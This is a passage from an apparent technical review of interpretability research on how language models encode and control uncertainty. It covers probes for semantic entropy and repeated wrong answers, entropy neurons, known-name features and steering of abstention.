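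This distinction matters for finding forks. When a model lacks the knowledge to choose between "Mia" and "Robin", the choice affects the final answer. Next-token entropy can be just as high when the model could write either "Queens, New York" or "New York City" to state the same fact. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar point about reasoning steps, where high entropy may reflect useful exploration or confusion, and low entropy may reflect premature commitment to a wrong path. A probe like the one Ahdritz and colleagues trained might distinguish missing knowledge from a choice of wording, but they studied only single tokens, not the answers that runs reach.

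### Is the information in use?

One general objection to probes, whatever property they predict, is that a probe may have learned the property itself rather than reading it from the model's activations. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels on 256 examples, including random ones, so its score on the training data is meaningless. Testing on new questions is better, but a probe can still do well on them by memorising which topics tend to have which label.

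A *control task* measures how much a probe can achieve in this way. Suppose the questions cover 200 topics. The researcher tosses a coin for each topic to decide whether all its questions are labeled high or low, then trains the same kind of probe on these labels. If the probe predicts the labels of new questions on the same topics almost as well as it predicts semantic entropy, its success with semantic entropy is little evidence about the network. Small probes are usually less able to learn such arbitrary labels. In Srey and colleagues' experiments, more complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, probably because they picked up more patterns specific to one dataset.

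Even when a control task rules this out, the network may not use the information to produce its answer. This may be true of human difficulty ratings. Encoding how hard people find a problem helps a model predict what they write about it, which is what the model is trained to do. The ratings were about equally readable from GPT-OSS-20B's activations at all three levels of reasoning effort, even though the model's own results changed.

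To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, one has to intervene. If w is the probe's vector of weights and x an activation, the simplest way is to subtract the part of x that lies along w:

x′ = x − (x · w) w / ‖w‖²

Now x′ · w = 0, so a linear probe σ(x · w) gives 0.5 for every question. The researcher then runs each question many times with the changed activations and checks whether the answers vary more or less than before. For comparison, the researcher also removes the same amount along a random direction, since any damage to the activations could make answers less stable.

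If the spread of answers changes only when the researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations, the network probably uses that information or something closely tied to it. If nothing changes, the network may hold the same information elsewhere, or the probe may read a by-product. Kossen and colleagues added passages to the prompt, and both the spread of answers and the probe's output fell. This shows that the probe can follow a change in spread, but the spread might have fallen in the same way without the activity the probe reads.

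## Can probes recognise a wrong answer that never changes?

Semantic entropy misses a wrong answer that a model gives in every run, because the answers vary no more than they do for a question the model reliably answers correctly. A probe could detect such an error only from a signal other than uncertainty.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) calls a wrong answer that never changes a *self-consistent error*. In its test, the model first answers a question by greedy decoding. If the answer is wrong, the model answers 15 more times at temperature 0.5. The error is self-consistent if all 16 answers have the same meaning, judged by the two-way entailment test that semantic entropy also uses. Otherwise, the error is inconsistent.

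To compare how easily detectors find the two kinds, they built two datasets for each model, with equal numbers of errors and equal numbers of correct answers. One contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones. This prevents a trained detector from doing better on one kind just because it saw more examples of it. They tested four types of detector:

- the average log-probability of the answer's tokens,
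- the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true,
- semantic entropy, from ten sampled answers,
- a probe on the activation at the answer's last token.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model | 0.63 | 0.76 |
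| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy's low score follows almost directly from how self-consistent errors are defined. An error counts as self-consistent only if 15 samples agreed, so ten more samples at the same temperature will nearly always agree too. Suppose every such error has an entropy of 0, and so does a share s of the correct answers. AUROC counts ties as half, so the score is s/2. Under this simplified assumption, a score of 0.46 means that about 92% of the correct answers also had an entropy of 0.

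The probe's scores are more informative, because the definition doesn't involve activations. Across four models and both datasets, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's own activations may not be enough to detect self-consistent errors. That's fair if the aim is a reliable detector, but even 0.75 is well above chance, so the probes do separate many repeated wrong answers from correct ones.

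The signal that probes use to detect self-consistent errors seems to depend more on the dataset than the one they use for inconsistent errors. Moving a probe to the other dataset lowered its score by an average of 0.06 for self-consistent errors and 0.02 for inconsistent ones. This would make sense if probes detect inconsistent errors mainly through uncertainty, which means the same thing in any dataset, and detect self-consistent errors partly through topics or phrasings that the model tends to get wrong.

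The probe was also a small neural network with three hidden layers, so some of the 0.79 may come from the probe's own computation. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes this risk for multilayer probes.

However, the last token may be a poor position for a probe. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared linear probes at several positions in longer responses. The best position was in the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". With Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the answer. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.02. Moving the probe might also improve detection of self-consistent errors.

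### What activations add to the output

Some of the information a probe uses may also be available from the model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the available output signals into one strong detector. Adding activations to it raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

These averages cover all errors, including those that can be detected from the output alone. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared confident and unsure answers to questions about financial reports, and found that probes helped most among the confident ones. Their advantage was largest for sign errors and for computation errors, in which the reasoning contains all the right numbers but arrives at a wrong value. Computation errors made up 38% to 53% of the confident wrong answers.

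A computation error may be easier to detect from activations than a false factual belief. When a model subtracts two numbers it should have divided, it has the information it needs to get the right answer, so its activations could contain some trace of the mismatch, but a model that learned a wrong date in training may have nothing to compare the date with.

### Reading a second model's activations

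Different models rarely share their self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, and found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same answer on only 9.6% of them. Most of these errors are therefore unlikely to come from faulty answer keys, because if the key were wrong, two good models would often both give the true answer and be marked wrong.

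They used this in a *cross-model probe*. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer without writing anything. A separate probe, trained on the verifier's activations, then produces its own error score. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

They chose the λ that worked best on validation data. With Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ rose from 0.79 to 0.87. With probes trained on TriviaQA instead, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

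In another test, they tried four verifiers on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent SciQ errors.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

The large verifiers did better on their own than the first model's probe. They probably store more of the answers, so their activations can reflect a conflict between a stored answer and the one in their input. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, so the activations of the model that made the error added nothing useful.

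A probe on a 3-billion-parameter verifier that only read the answer did almost as well as the probe on the 7-billion-parameter model that produced it. Much of what the original probe detects must therefore be available to any model that reads the text, for example that the question looks hard or the answer looks implausible. The original probe needn't be detecting how the error came about.

The gain from a second model doesn't prove that the first model's activations lack the missing information. They could hold it at another token or in a form the probe can't detect. Averaging two imperfect probes can also raise the score because their mistakes partly cancel out. Combining two probes on different layers of the first model would control for this. That combination might well match the gains of 0.01 to 0.02 from the small verifiers, but it's less likely to match the gain of about 0.05 from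 Llama 3.1 70B.

### Do larger models repeat more of their errors?

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ and TriviaQA, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

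This agrees with Hägele and colleagues' finding that error incoherence fell with model size on easy MMLU questions, but not with the noisy trend on the hardest questions, where incoherence stayed level or rose. Bias also fell with size at every level of difficulty, which seems hard to reconcile with a stable number of self-consistent errors.

The two studies may measure different things. Tan and colleagues count questions whose greedy answer is wrong, while error incoherence also includes occasional wrong runs on questions the model usually gets right. The made-up example below has 100 questions, each with only one wrong answer the model might give, and uses the Brier version of the measure.

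| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions wrong in every run | 10 | 10 |
| Questions right in 20% of runs | 30 | 10 |
| Questions right in 80% of runs | 0 | 20 |
| Questions right in every run | 60 | 60 |
| Total bias² | 58.4 | 34.4 |
| Total variance | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Error incoherence | 0.14 | 0.22 |

If the greedy answer is always the most common one, inconsistent errors fall from 30 to 10 and self-consistent errors stay at 10, as in the counts. Yet bias falls and error incoherence rises, as on the hardest MMLU questions. This is because the larger model usually answers 20 of those 30 questions correctly, so they no longer count as errors, but they contribute as much variance as before.

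The difference between counting errors and measuring a share is therefore enough to produce opposite trends, though it may not be the only cause. The Qwen3 models reasoned before answering MMLU questions, while the older models in the other study answered short factual questions. A model that has learned a wrong fact has little chance of correcting it on a recall question. But when a problem can be worked out by reasoning, a larger model may solve it in at least some runs even if a smaller model always gets it wrong.

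The mix of errors also seems to depend on the task. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) sorted errors into those that persist when the prompt changes and those that look random. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, persisted, while Med-HALT, a medical test, had a much higher share of random ones. *HalluGuard* (2026) sorted errors by cause and attributed 98.1% of those on MATH-500, a mathematics test, to reasoning and 1.9% to wrong facts. It didn't sort them by whether they repeat, so it can't show that reasoning errors vary more than factual ones.

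The raw Qwen3 answers that Graham and colleagues reanalysed would allow a better comparison. One could count the repeated and varying errors at each model size and calculate error incoherence from the same runs. If the number of repeated errors stays flat across sizes there too, the tasks probably don't matter much. If it falls, reasoning or the type of question is the more likely explanation.

### Error types from repeated sampling

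Orgad and colleagues used a finer classification than a two-way split. They had four 7- and 8-billion-parameter models answer each TriviaQA question 30 times at temperature 1, and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers:

- *refuses to answer*, in at least half of the samples,
- *consistently correct*, right in at least half,
- *consistently incorrect*, the same wrong answer in at least half,
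- *two competing*, a right and a wrong answer that each appear at least five times, with counts no more than five apart,
- *many answers*, more than ten different ones.

The types overlap somewhat, but together they cover 96% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors. For each type, a probe was tested on telling it apart from all the others, using the activations from a single greedy answer. The ranges below cover the four models.

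| Type | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | 0.84–0.90 |

The activations are a good indication that a model's answers will vary widely, which fits the results for semantic entropy probes. They are much less useful for recognising a wrong answer that the model gives repeatedly. Orgad and colleagues stress that the low scores are still well above chance.

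These scores are lower than the 0.75 to 0.86 that Tan and colleagues report for self-consistent errors, but the tasks differ. Tan's probe separated repeated errors only from correct answers, while Orgad's also separated them from other kinds of error. Orgad's target group was also more mixed, because a question counts as consistently incorrect whether the same wrong answer appears in 15 of the 30 samples or in all of them.

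Another experiment used a probe trained to detect errors to pick the best of the 30 answers. This barely improved accuracy on questions the model already mostly got right. Accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the model usually gave one wrong answer but occasionally the right one, or where it gave two competing answers. Orgad and colleagues infer that a model can encode the correct answer internally and still tend to give a wrong one.

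The results with small verifiers in the cross-model experiment suggest a more modest reading, that a model may be better at recognising a plausible answer than at producing it. The probe compares activations computed after the model has written different answers. The experiment also doesn't help with errors that never change, because the probe can't choose the right answer if it isn't among the 30 samples.

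### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Repeated errors aren't always due to missing knowledge. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five at temperature 0.5. They then asked the questions again with a different introduction, such as one in which a child wants help with a school project, and kept those that the model now got wrong with greedy decoding.

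The model's certainty was measured in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most probable token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the threshold for certainty was the value that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. Even with these thresholds, the model counted as certain in 10% to 40% of its wrong answers.

The effect also occurs with ordinary prompts. A follow-up study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used several prompts, including simple instructions to be accurate. Across these prompts, models gave wrong answers to 3% to 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

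In both studies, the model shows its knowledge under one prompt and makes the error under another, so the bias-variance split depends on which prompts the runs use. If the model says "Arctic fox" in every run with the second prompt, its error with that prompt is all bias. But if half the runs use each prompt, the same behaviour produces an error incoherence of 0.5. Hägele and colleagues changed the example questions between groups of runs, which can have the same effect.

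Confident errors carry over from one prompt to another more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, 27% of the confident errors made under either of two prompts occurred under both, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Still, most confident errors occurred under only one prompt.

*HACK* also steered 48 attention heads with the difference in means between correct and wrong answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had got wrong in all six attempts. Each group had its own steering vector, so one vector may just have worked better than the other. But the difference appeared in all three models and under every type of prompt, so it is fairly good evidence that errors made with the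 relevant knowledge differ internally from errors made without it.

A model may repeat one wrong answer or give a new one each time, whether or not it knows the right answer. Self-consistent errors therefore probably include cases where the network lacks the right answer and cases where it has the right answer but produces something else. The second kind seems to be common in newer models too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that one Claude model knew both relevant facts in most of the cases where it chose wrongly.

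### Where the line falls

Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on how many samples one takes. If a model gives its usual wrong answer with probability q in each sample, the chance that all k samples contain that answer is q^k.

| Probability of the usual wrong answer | 5 samples | 15 samples | 30 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 21% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 46% | 21% | 0.6% |
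| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 74% | 37% |

With 15 samples, an error that the model repeats 95% of the time is about as likely to get one label as the other. A probe trained on these labels learns from many borderline cases whose labels are partly due to chance.

Temperature matters just as much. When the answer is one of two possible tokens, halving the temperature squares the odds between them. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 81 to 1 at temperature 0.5, for a probability of 0.988. The chance that 15 samples all agree rises from 21% to 83%, even though the network is unchanged. The effect is harder to calculate for long responses, because different early tokens lead to different later activations.

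Tan and colleagues tested only one setting, 15 samples at temperature 0.5, so we can't tell from their counts how much the scaling result depends on these choices. If larger models put more probability on their most likely answers, some errors that were inconsistent in smaller models will become self-consistent. The number of self-consistent errors could then stay stable even if larger models correct some of them.

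The difference in how well probes detect the two groups doesn't require two distinct kinds of error either. If confidence varies continuously and correct answers tend to have more of it, then dividing the errors at any level of confidence puts those most like correct answers on the high-confidence side, and any detector that relies partly on confidence will do worse there. The evidence supports an internal difference between errors at the two ends of the scale, since widely varying errors come with a readable signal of uncertainty that repeated ones mostly lack, but it doesn't show a boundary between them.

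*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) proposes a more fundamental difference, in the model's weights. If a model learned a fact from many different contexts, small changes to the weights should hardly affect its answer. If it learned a "stubborn" wrong answer from sparse or noisy data, that answer should be just as confident but change more easily under the same weight changes. This would distinguish repeated errors from knowledge even when the output probabilities look the same. It would not by itself separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors like the Arctic fox one, where the model has also learned the right answer.

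To test directly whether inconsistent and self-consistent errors are different kinds of error, researchers could train a probe only on inconsistent errors and test it on self-consistent ones, then do the reverse. Tan and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of error. If the probes transfer well in both directions, the two groups probably share an internal signal that differs only in strength. If they don't, researchers should repeat the test with correct answers that are as consistent as the errors, because otherwise a probe can succeed on one group and fail on the other just by detecting confidence.

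## Which parts of a network set how uncertain its output is?

Probes can detect signs of uncertainty in activations, but researchers need interventions to find the components that produce that uncertainty. The best understood components act at the end of the network, on the next-token probabilities. Others act in earlier layers and affect whether a chat model answers a question or how doubtful its answer sounds.

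### Entropy neurons

A *neuron* is one of the numbers that a feed-forward step computes before its output. The step multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's vector of output weights and adds the result to the residual stream. Neurons in the last layer usually affect the output by raising the scores of some tokens relative to others. A few barely do this, even though their output weights are unusually large. These are called *entropy neurons* because changing them changes the entropy of the next-token distribution.

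Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how this happens. It depends on *layer normalisation*, a step between the last layer and the unembedding matrix. This step subtracts the mean of an activation's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, which gives all activations about the same length. An entropy neuron then works as follows:

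1. It adds a vector in directions that the unembedding matrix multiplies by almost 0, so it has little direct effect on the scores.
2. The added vector makes the activation longer.
3. Normalisation divides the longer activation by a larger number, which shrinks the part of it that does determine the scores.
4. All scores shrink by the same factor. The softmax turns them into a flatter distribution, in which the tokens keep their ranking.

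If the added vector is at right angles to the rest of the activation and c times as long, the total length grows by a factor of √(1 + c²), and the scores shrink by the same factor. To halve the scores, the added vector must be √3, or about 1.7, times as long as the rest of the activation. This may be why these neurons have such large weights.

Halving the scores has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 2. But the user sets one temperature for the whole response, while the network recalculates the neuron's value at every token.

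In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, the unembedding matrix converts 768 numbers into 50,257 scores. Surprisingly, some directions in its input have little effect on the scores, even though there are far more scores than inputs. Stolfo and colleagues split the input into 768 perpendicular directions and measured how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. The amplification was close to 0 for about a dozen of them, and the entropy neurons' output lay almost entirely in those directions. Such directions seem to be more pronounced in models trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

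To test the mechanism, the researchers replaced a neuron's value with its average over many texts (*mean ablation*) and measured the change in the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. They then repeated the ablation with the divisor in the normalisation step held at its original value. If a neuron works by changing that divisor, the second ablation should have much less effect than the first. The two ablations had about the same effect for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons the second had clearly less effect, in some cases only a small fraction of the first.

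Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect must therefore come from some other mechanism. In Llama 2 7B, ablating these neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely the most probable token.

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small reduces the loss when the model is confidently wrong and slightly increases it when the model is right. In one text, for example, the model confidently and wrongly predicts "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes". The neuron's value rises at that point, which flattens the output distribution and lowers the loss.

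The same neuron is active when the model copies repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. During the repetition, *induction heads*, a type of attention head, raise the probability of the token that followed the current one the first time, so the model becomes very certain. When the researchers capped the neuron at its average value over the first 100 tokens, entropy during the repetition fell by up to 70%. When they disabled three induction heads, the neuron's value dropped nearly to its earlier level. The induction heads therefore make the model more certain but also activate a neuron that makes it less certain. Capping two other entropy neurons slightly increased entropy, so these neurons don't all have the same effect.

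### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found *token-frequency neurons*, which directly add to each token's score an amount proportional to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. If the constant of proportionality is c, this multiplies the odds between two tokens by the ratio of their frequencies to the power c. For example, suppose two tokens would otherwise have a probability of 50% each, and one is 100 times as common in the training text as the other. With c = 0.1, the odds in favour of the common token become 100^0.1, or about 1.6 to 1, which raises its probability to 61%. These neurons can therefore change the ranking of tokens, which entropy neurons hardly do.

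A model's output tends to be closer to the overall token frequencies when its entropy is high. The neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely, in Pythia 410M, moves the output towards those frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. They infer that the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

All these experiments measured the entropy, loss or distribution of the next token, and none measured how whole answers vary. Stolfo and colleagues name question answering and reasoning as areas for future work.

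### A test with retrieved documents

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to question answering. It studies *retrieval-augmented generation*, where a model answers from documents that a search system has added to its prompt. A good answer often copies from those documents, so induction heads should be involved. On questions that the models answered correctly, ablating the five strongest induction heads made the right answer less probable, increased entropy and reduced the activity of the entropy neurons. In all three models tested this way, ablating the 30 strongest entropy neurons lowered entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect. Random neurons with equally large output weights would have been a stricter comparison, because removing any large vector changes the activation's length.

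Induction heads thus affect entropy in two opposite ways. Removing them increases entropy, which suggests that their direct support for the right answer has the larger effect. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that the entropy neurons nevertheless explain why a correct answer copied from a document can have high entropy. To compensate, they multiply a response's entropy by a factor that is small when induction heads are active. For Llama 2 7B on a set of web questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting hallucinations from 0.65 to 0.72. They calculate the factor from attention patterns, so the improvement is only indirect evidence about entropy neurons.

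The models had 4 to 13 billion parameters, and the study measured entropy token by token. No published test of entropy neurons seems to use models that reason at length or to compare repeated runs.

### Flatter probabilities change bias too

The effect on error incoherence can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose a question has three single-token options, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If entropy neurons halve the scores, the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The table shows the Brier version of error incoherence over many runs for each possible right answer.

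| Right option | Scores | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2, 1, 0 | 1.02 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| B | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| A | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Halving the scores leaves A as the most common answer. If B is correct, the model is now right more often, so bias² falls while variance rises, and incoherence goes up. If A is correct, variance rises by the same amount, but bias² doubles, so incoherence goes down. In both cases, incoherence moves towards 0.5, the value for random guessing.

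A mechanism that controls only uncertainty therefore affects more than variance. We can't predict whether it will raise or lower incoherence without knowing whether the model's favourite answer is right. The KL version of incoherence behaves differently. Halving the scores raises it from about 0.44 to 0.71 if B is right, and leaves it close to 1 if A is right.

Flattening can also turn a self-consistent error into an inconsistent one. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1. Halving the scores takes the square root of the odds, reducing them to about 10 to 1, or a probability of 0.91. The chance that 15 samples all contain this answer falls from 86% to 24%, even though the ranking of the answers stays the same.

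Small changes can matter when the sampler has a cut-off. Under the 95% cut-off that Hägele and colleagues used for Qwen3, if one token has a probability of 96% and another has 4%, every run draws the first. Shrinking the scores by 15% lowers the first token's probability to about 94%, and some runs can then draw the second. At a forking token, this would let runs reach an answer that none reached before. Shrinking the scores would make no difference with greedy decoding, because it doesn't change the tokens' ranking.

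In a long response, flattening the next-token distribution at a forking token could change even the most common final answer, because the text that follows can differ. At other tokens, flattening may only make the wording vary more. Measuring an entropy neuron's effect on the next token therefore doesn't show how it affects the variance of answers.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

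Entropy neurons act on scores that earlier layers have largely determined. Other components affect whether the network retrieves the relevant fact.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such components with *sparse autoencoders*, which are networks trained to express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction, called a *feature*, is inactive on most inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. In the middle layers, some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, a known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan", and an unknown-name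 feature on the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

They then tested what these features do in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using 100 questions about unknown names. The unmodified model refused to answer some of them. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it refuse nearly all of them, and strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. They also changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, which made refusals much rarer. This second test is better evidence that the model normally uses the feature, because strengthening a feature meant adding a vector about twice as long as the activations themselves, and such a large change could have effects that the feature doesn't normally have. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

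The features also affect recall. When the model answers a question about a player, certain attention heads in later layers carry facts from the player's name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature to a known name reduced the heads' attention to that name, and adding the known-name feature to an unknown name increased it.

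This could make sampled answers vary more between runs, because when the heads carry less information about a name, no single answer may stand out. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this. They measured refusals, attention, and the model's preference for "Yes" or "No" when asked if it was sure it knew a name. In a separate analysis of an earlier Gemma chat model, they found a feature that is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain facts. The feature's activation just before the answer distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73, but they used it only for prediction.

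A model can recognize a name and still give a wrong answer about it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering the recognition features also worked in this case, even though the stored fact was wrong.

### Refusing by default

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, a familiar name switches off a refusal, which lets the model answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this pathway in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a copy of the model in which interpretable features replace the feed-forward neurons. They checked the result by changing the same features in the original model.

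Any question to the assistant seems to activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promote a refusal. Features for known names and known answers suppress this group. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features related to Jordan activate the known-answer features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball". With the made-up name Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses the refusal, and the model responds that it has no record of such a person. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

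The pathway can misfire when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Some known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised the name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the features were inactive and the model declined to name a paper.

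This explains why the model answers when it should decline, but not why it gives that particular answer or whether it would repeat it. Once the refusal is suppressed, the variation depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the possible answers. For Karpathy, one famous paper may have most of that probability, which would produce the same error in most runs. For Batkin, no sport stands out, so the guesses would probably vary. Lindsey and colleagues report whether the model answered or refused on single prompts, but they don't report repeated runs.

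They also found signs that the pathway is incomplete. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Their tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Steering expressed doubt

A model's wording can sound more or less certain independently of how much its answers vary. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* identified a direction in the activations that controls how certain the wording sounds. The direction is the mean activation at the last token of questions the model answered doubtfully, minus the mean for questions it answered confidently. Adding this vector during a run made answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more confident. This worked in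 Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and a vector from one set of questions also worked on others.

Expressed doubt was only loosely related to semantic entropy. On three tests of factual knowledge, the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.59 (TriviaQA), 0.38 (NQ Open) and 0.05 (PopQA). The study therefore used steering to align the two. When a question had high semantic entropy but the model answered it confidently, the researchers added the doubt vector in proportion to the gap. The table shows the share of all questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly in confident wording. In the random column, the added vectors pointed in random directions.

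| Questions | Before steering | Random vectors | Doubt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

On TriviaQA, random vectors produced about three quarters of the reduction, so the choice of direction mattered little there, though it mattered much more on the other two datasets. Averaged over all three, the refusal rate rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and the share of correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing confident wrong answers with refusals or hedged wording, not with correct answers.

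This study came closer than the others to connecting an intervention with variance, because semantic entropy measures how much whole short answers vary. But it used semantic entropy to set the steering strength. Its main results cover wrong answers, refusals, expressed doubt and how well that doubt matches semantic entropy, but not whether steering changed semantic entropy itself.

### Steering the choice to abstain

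Several studies of newer models steer the model's confidence and count how often it *abstains*, or declines to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compares two sets of trials to get steering vectors for Gemma 3 27B. In one set, the model was much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining, and in the other it wasn't. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Steering towards high confidence shifted probability from abstaining to the actual answers.

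*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested the confidence that Gemma 4 states in words. The activation directions that predicted whether the model would abstain were nearly at right angles to those that encoded whether its answer was correct. Steering towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more, while steering towards high stated confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

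An intervention can also override the text a model is given. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), models answered questions about passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. Strong steering towards "unanswerable" made them abstain on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of the answerable ones. With strong steering the other way, they abstained on 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. The direction controls abstention, but at these strengths the models' behaviour no longer depended much on whether the passage contained the answer.

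Whether a model encodes that a question has no answer seems partly separate from whether it declines to answer. A LessWrong post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a clear internal signal for whether a question is answerable, distinct from its tendency to abstain. Models may also abstain through more than one mechanism. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines separate directions for ambiguous questions, gaps in the model's knowledge and harmful requests.

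None of these experiments on neurons, features or steering directions reports how the intervention changed the variation between complete runs. Abstention rates can't replace this measurement, because steering can change how often a model answers without changing how its answers vary. Suppose a model abstains in 60% of runs, answers A in 24% and answers B in 16%. If steering lowers abstention to 10% and raises A to 54% and B to 36%, the model answers more than twice as often, but the ratio of A to B is still three to two.

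Counting abstentions as wrong answers can also make a model's answers look less consistent than they are. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in half of its runs and abstains in the rest. If an abstention counts as a different wrong answer, the Brier incoherence is 0.25. It falls to 0 if steering makes the model either give that answer in every run or abstain in every run. If we exclude abstentions, incoherence is 0 even before steering, because the model never gave more than one answer.

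## Which competing computations could make an error vary or repeat?

Entropy neurons may make answers vary more, but other parts of the network determine which answers get high scores. Those parts can conflict, for example when one retrieves a fact and another copies a contradictory claim from the prompt.

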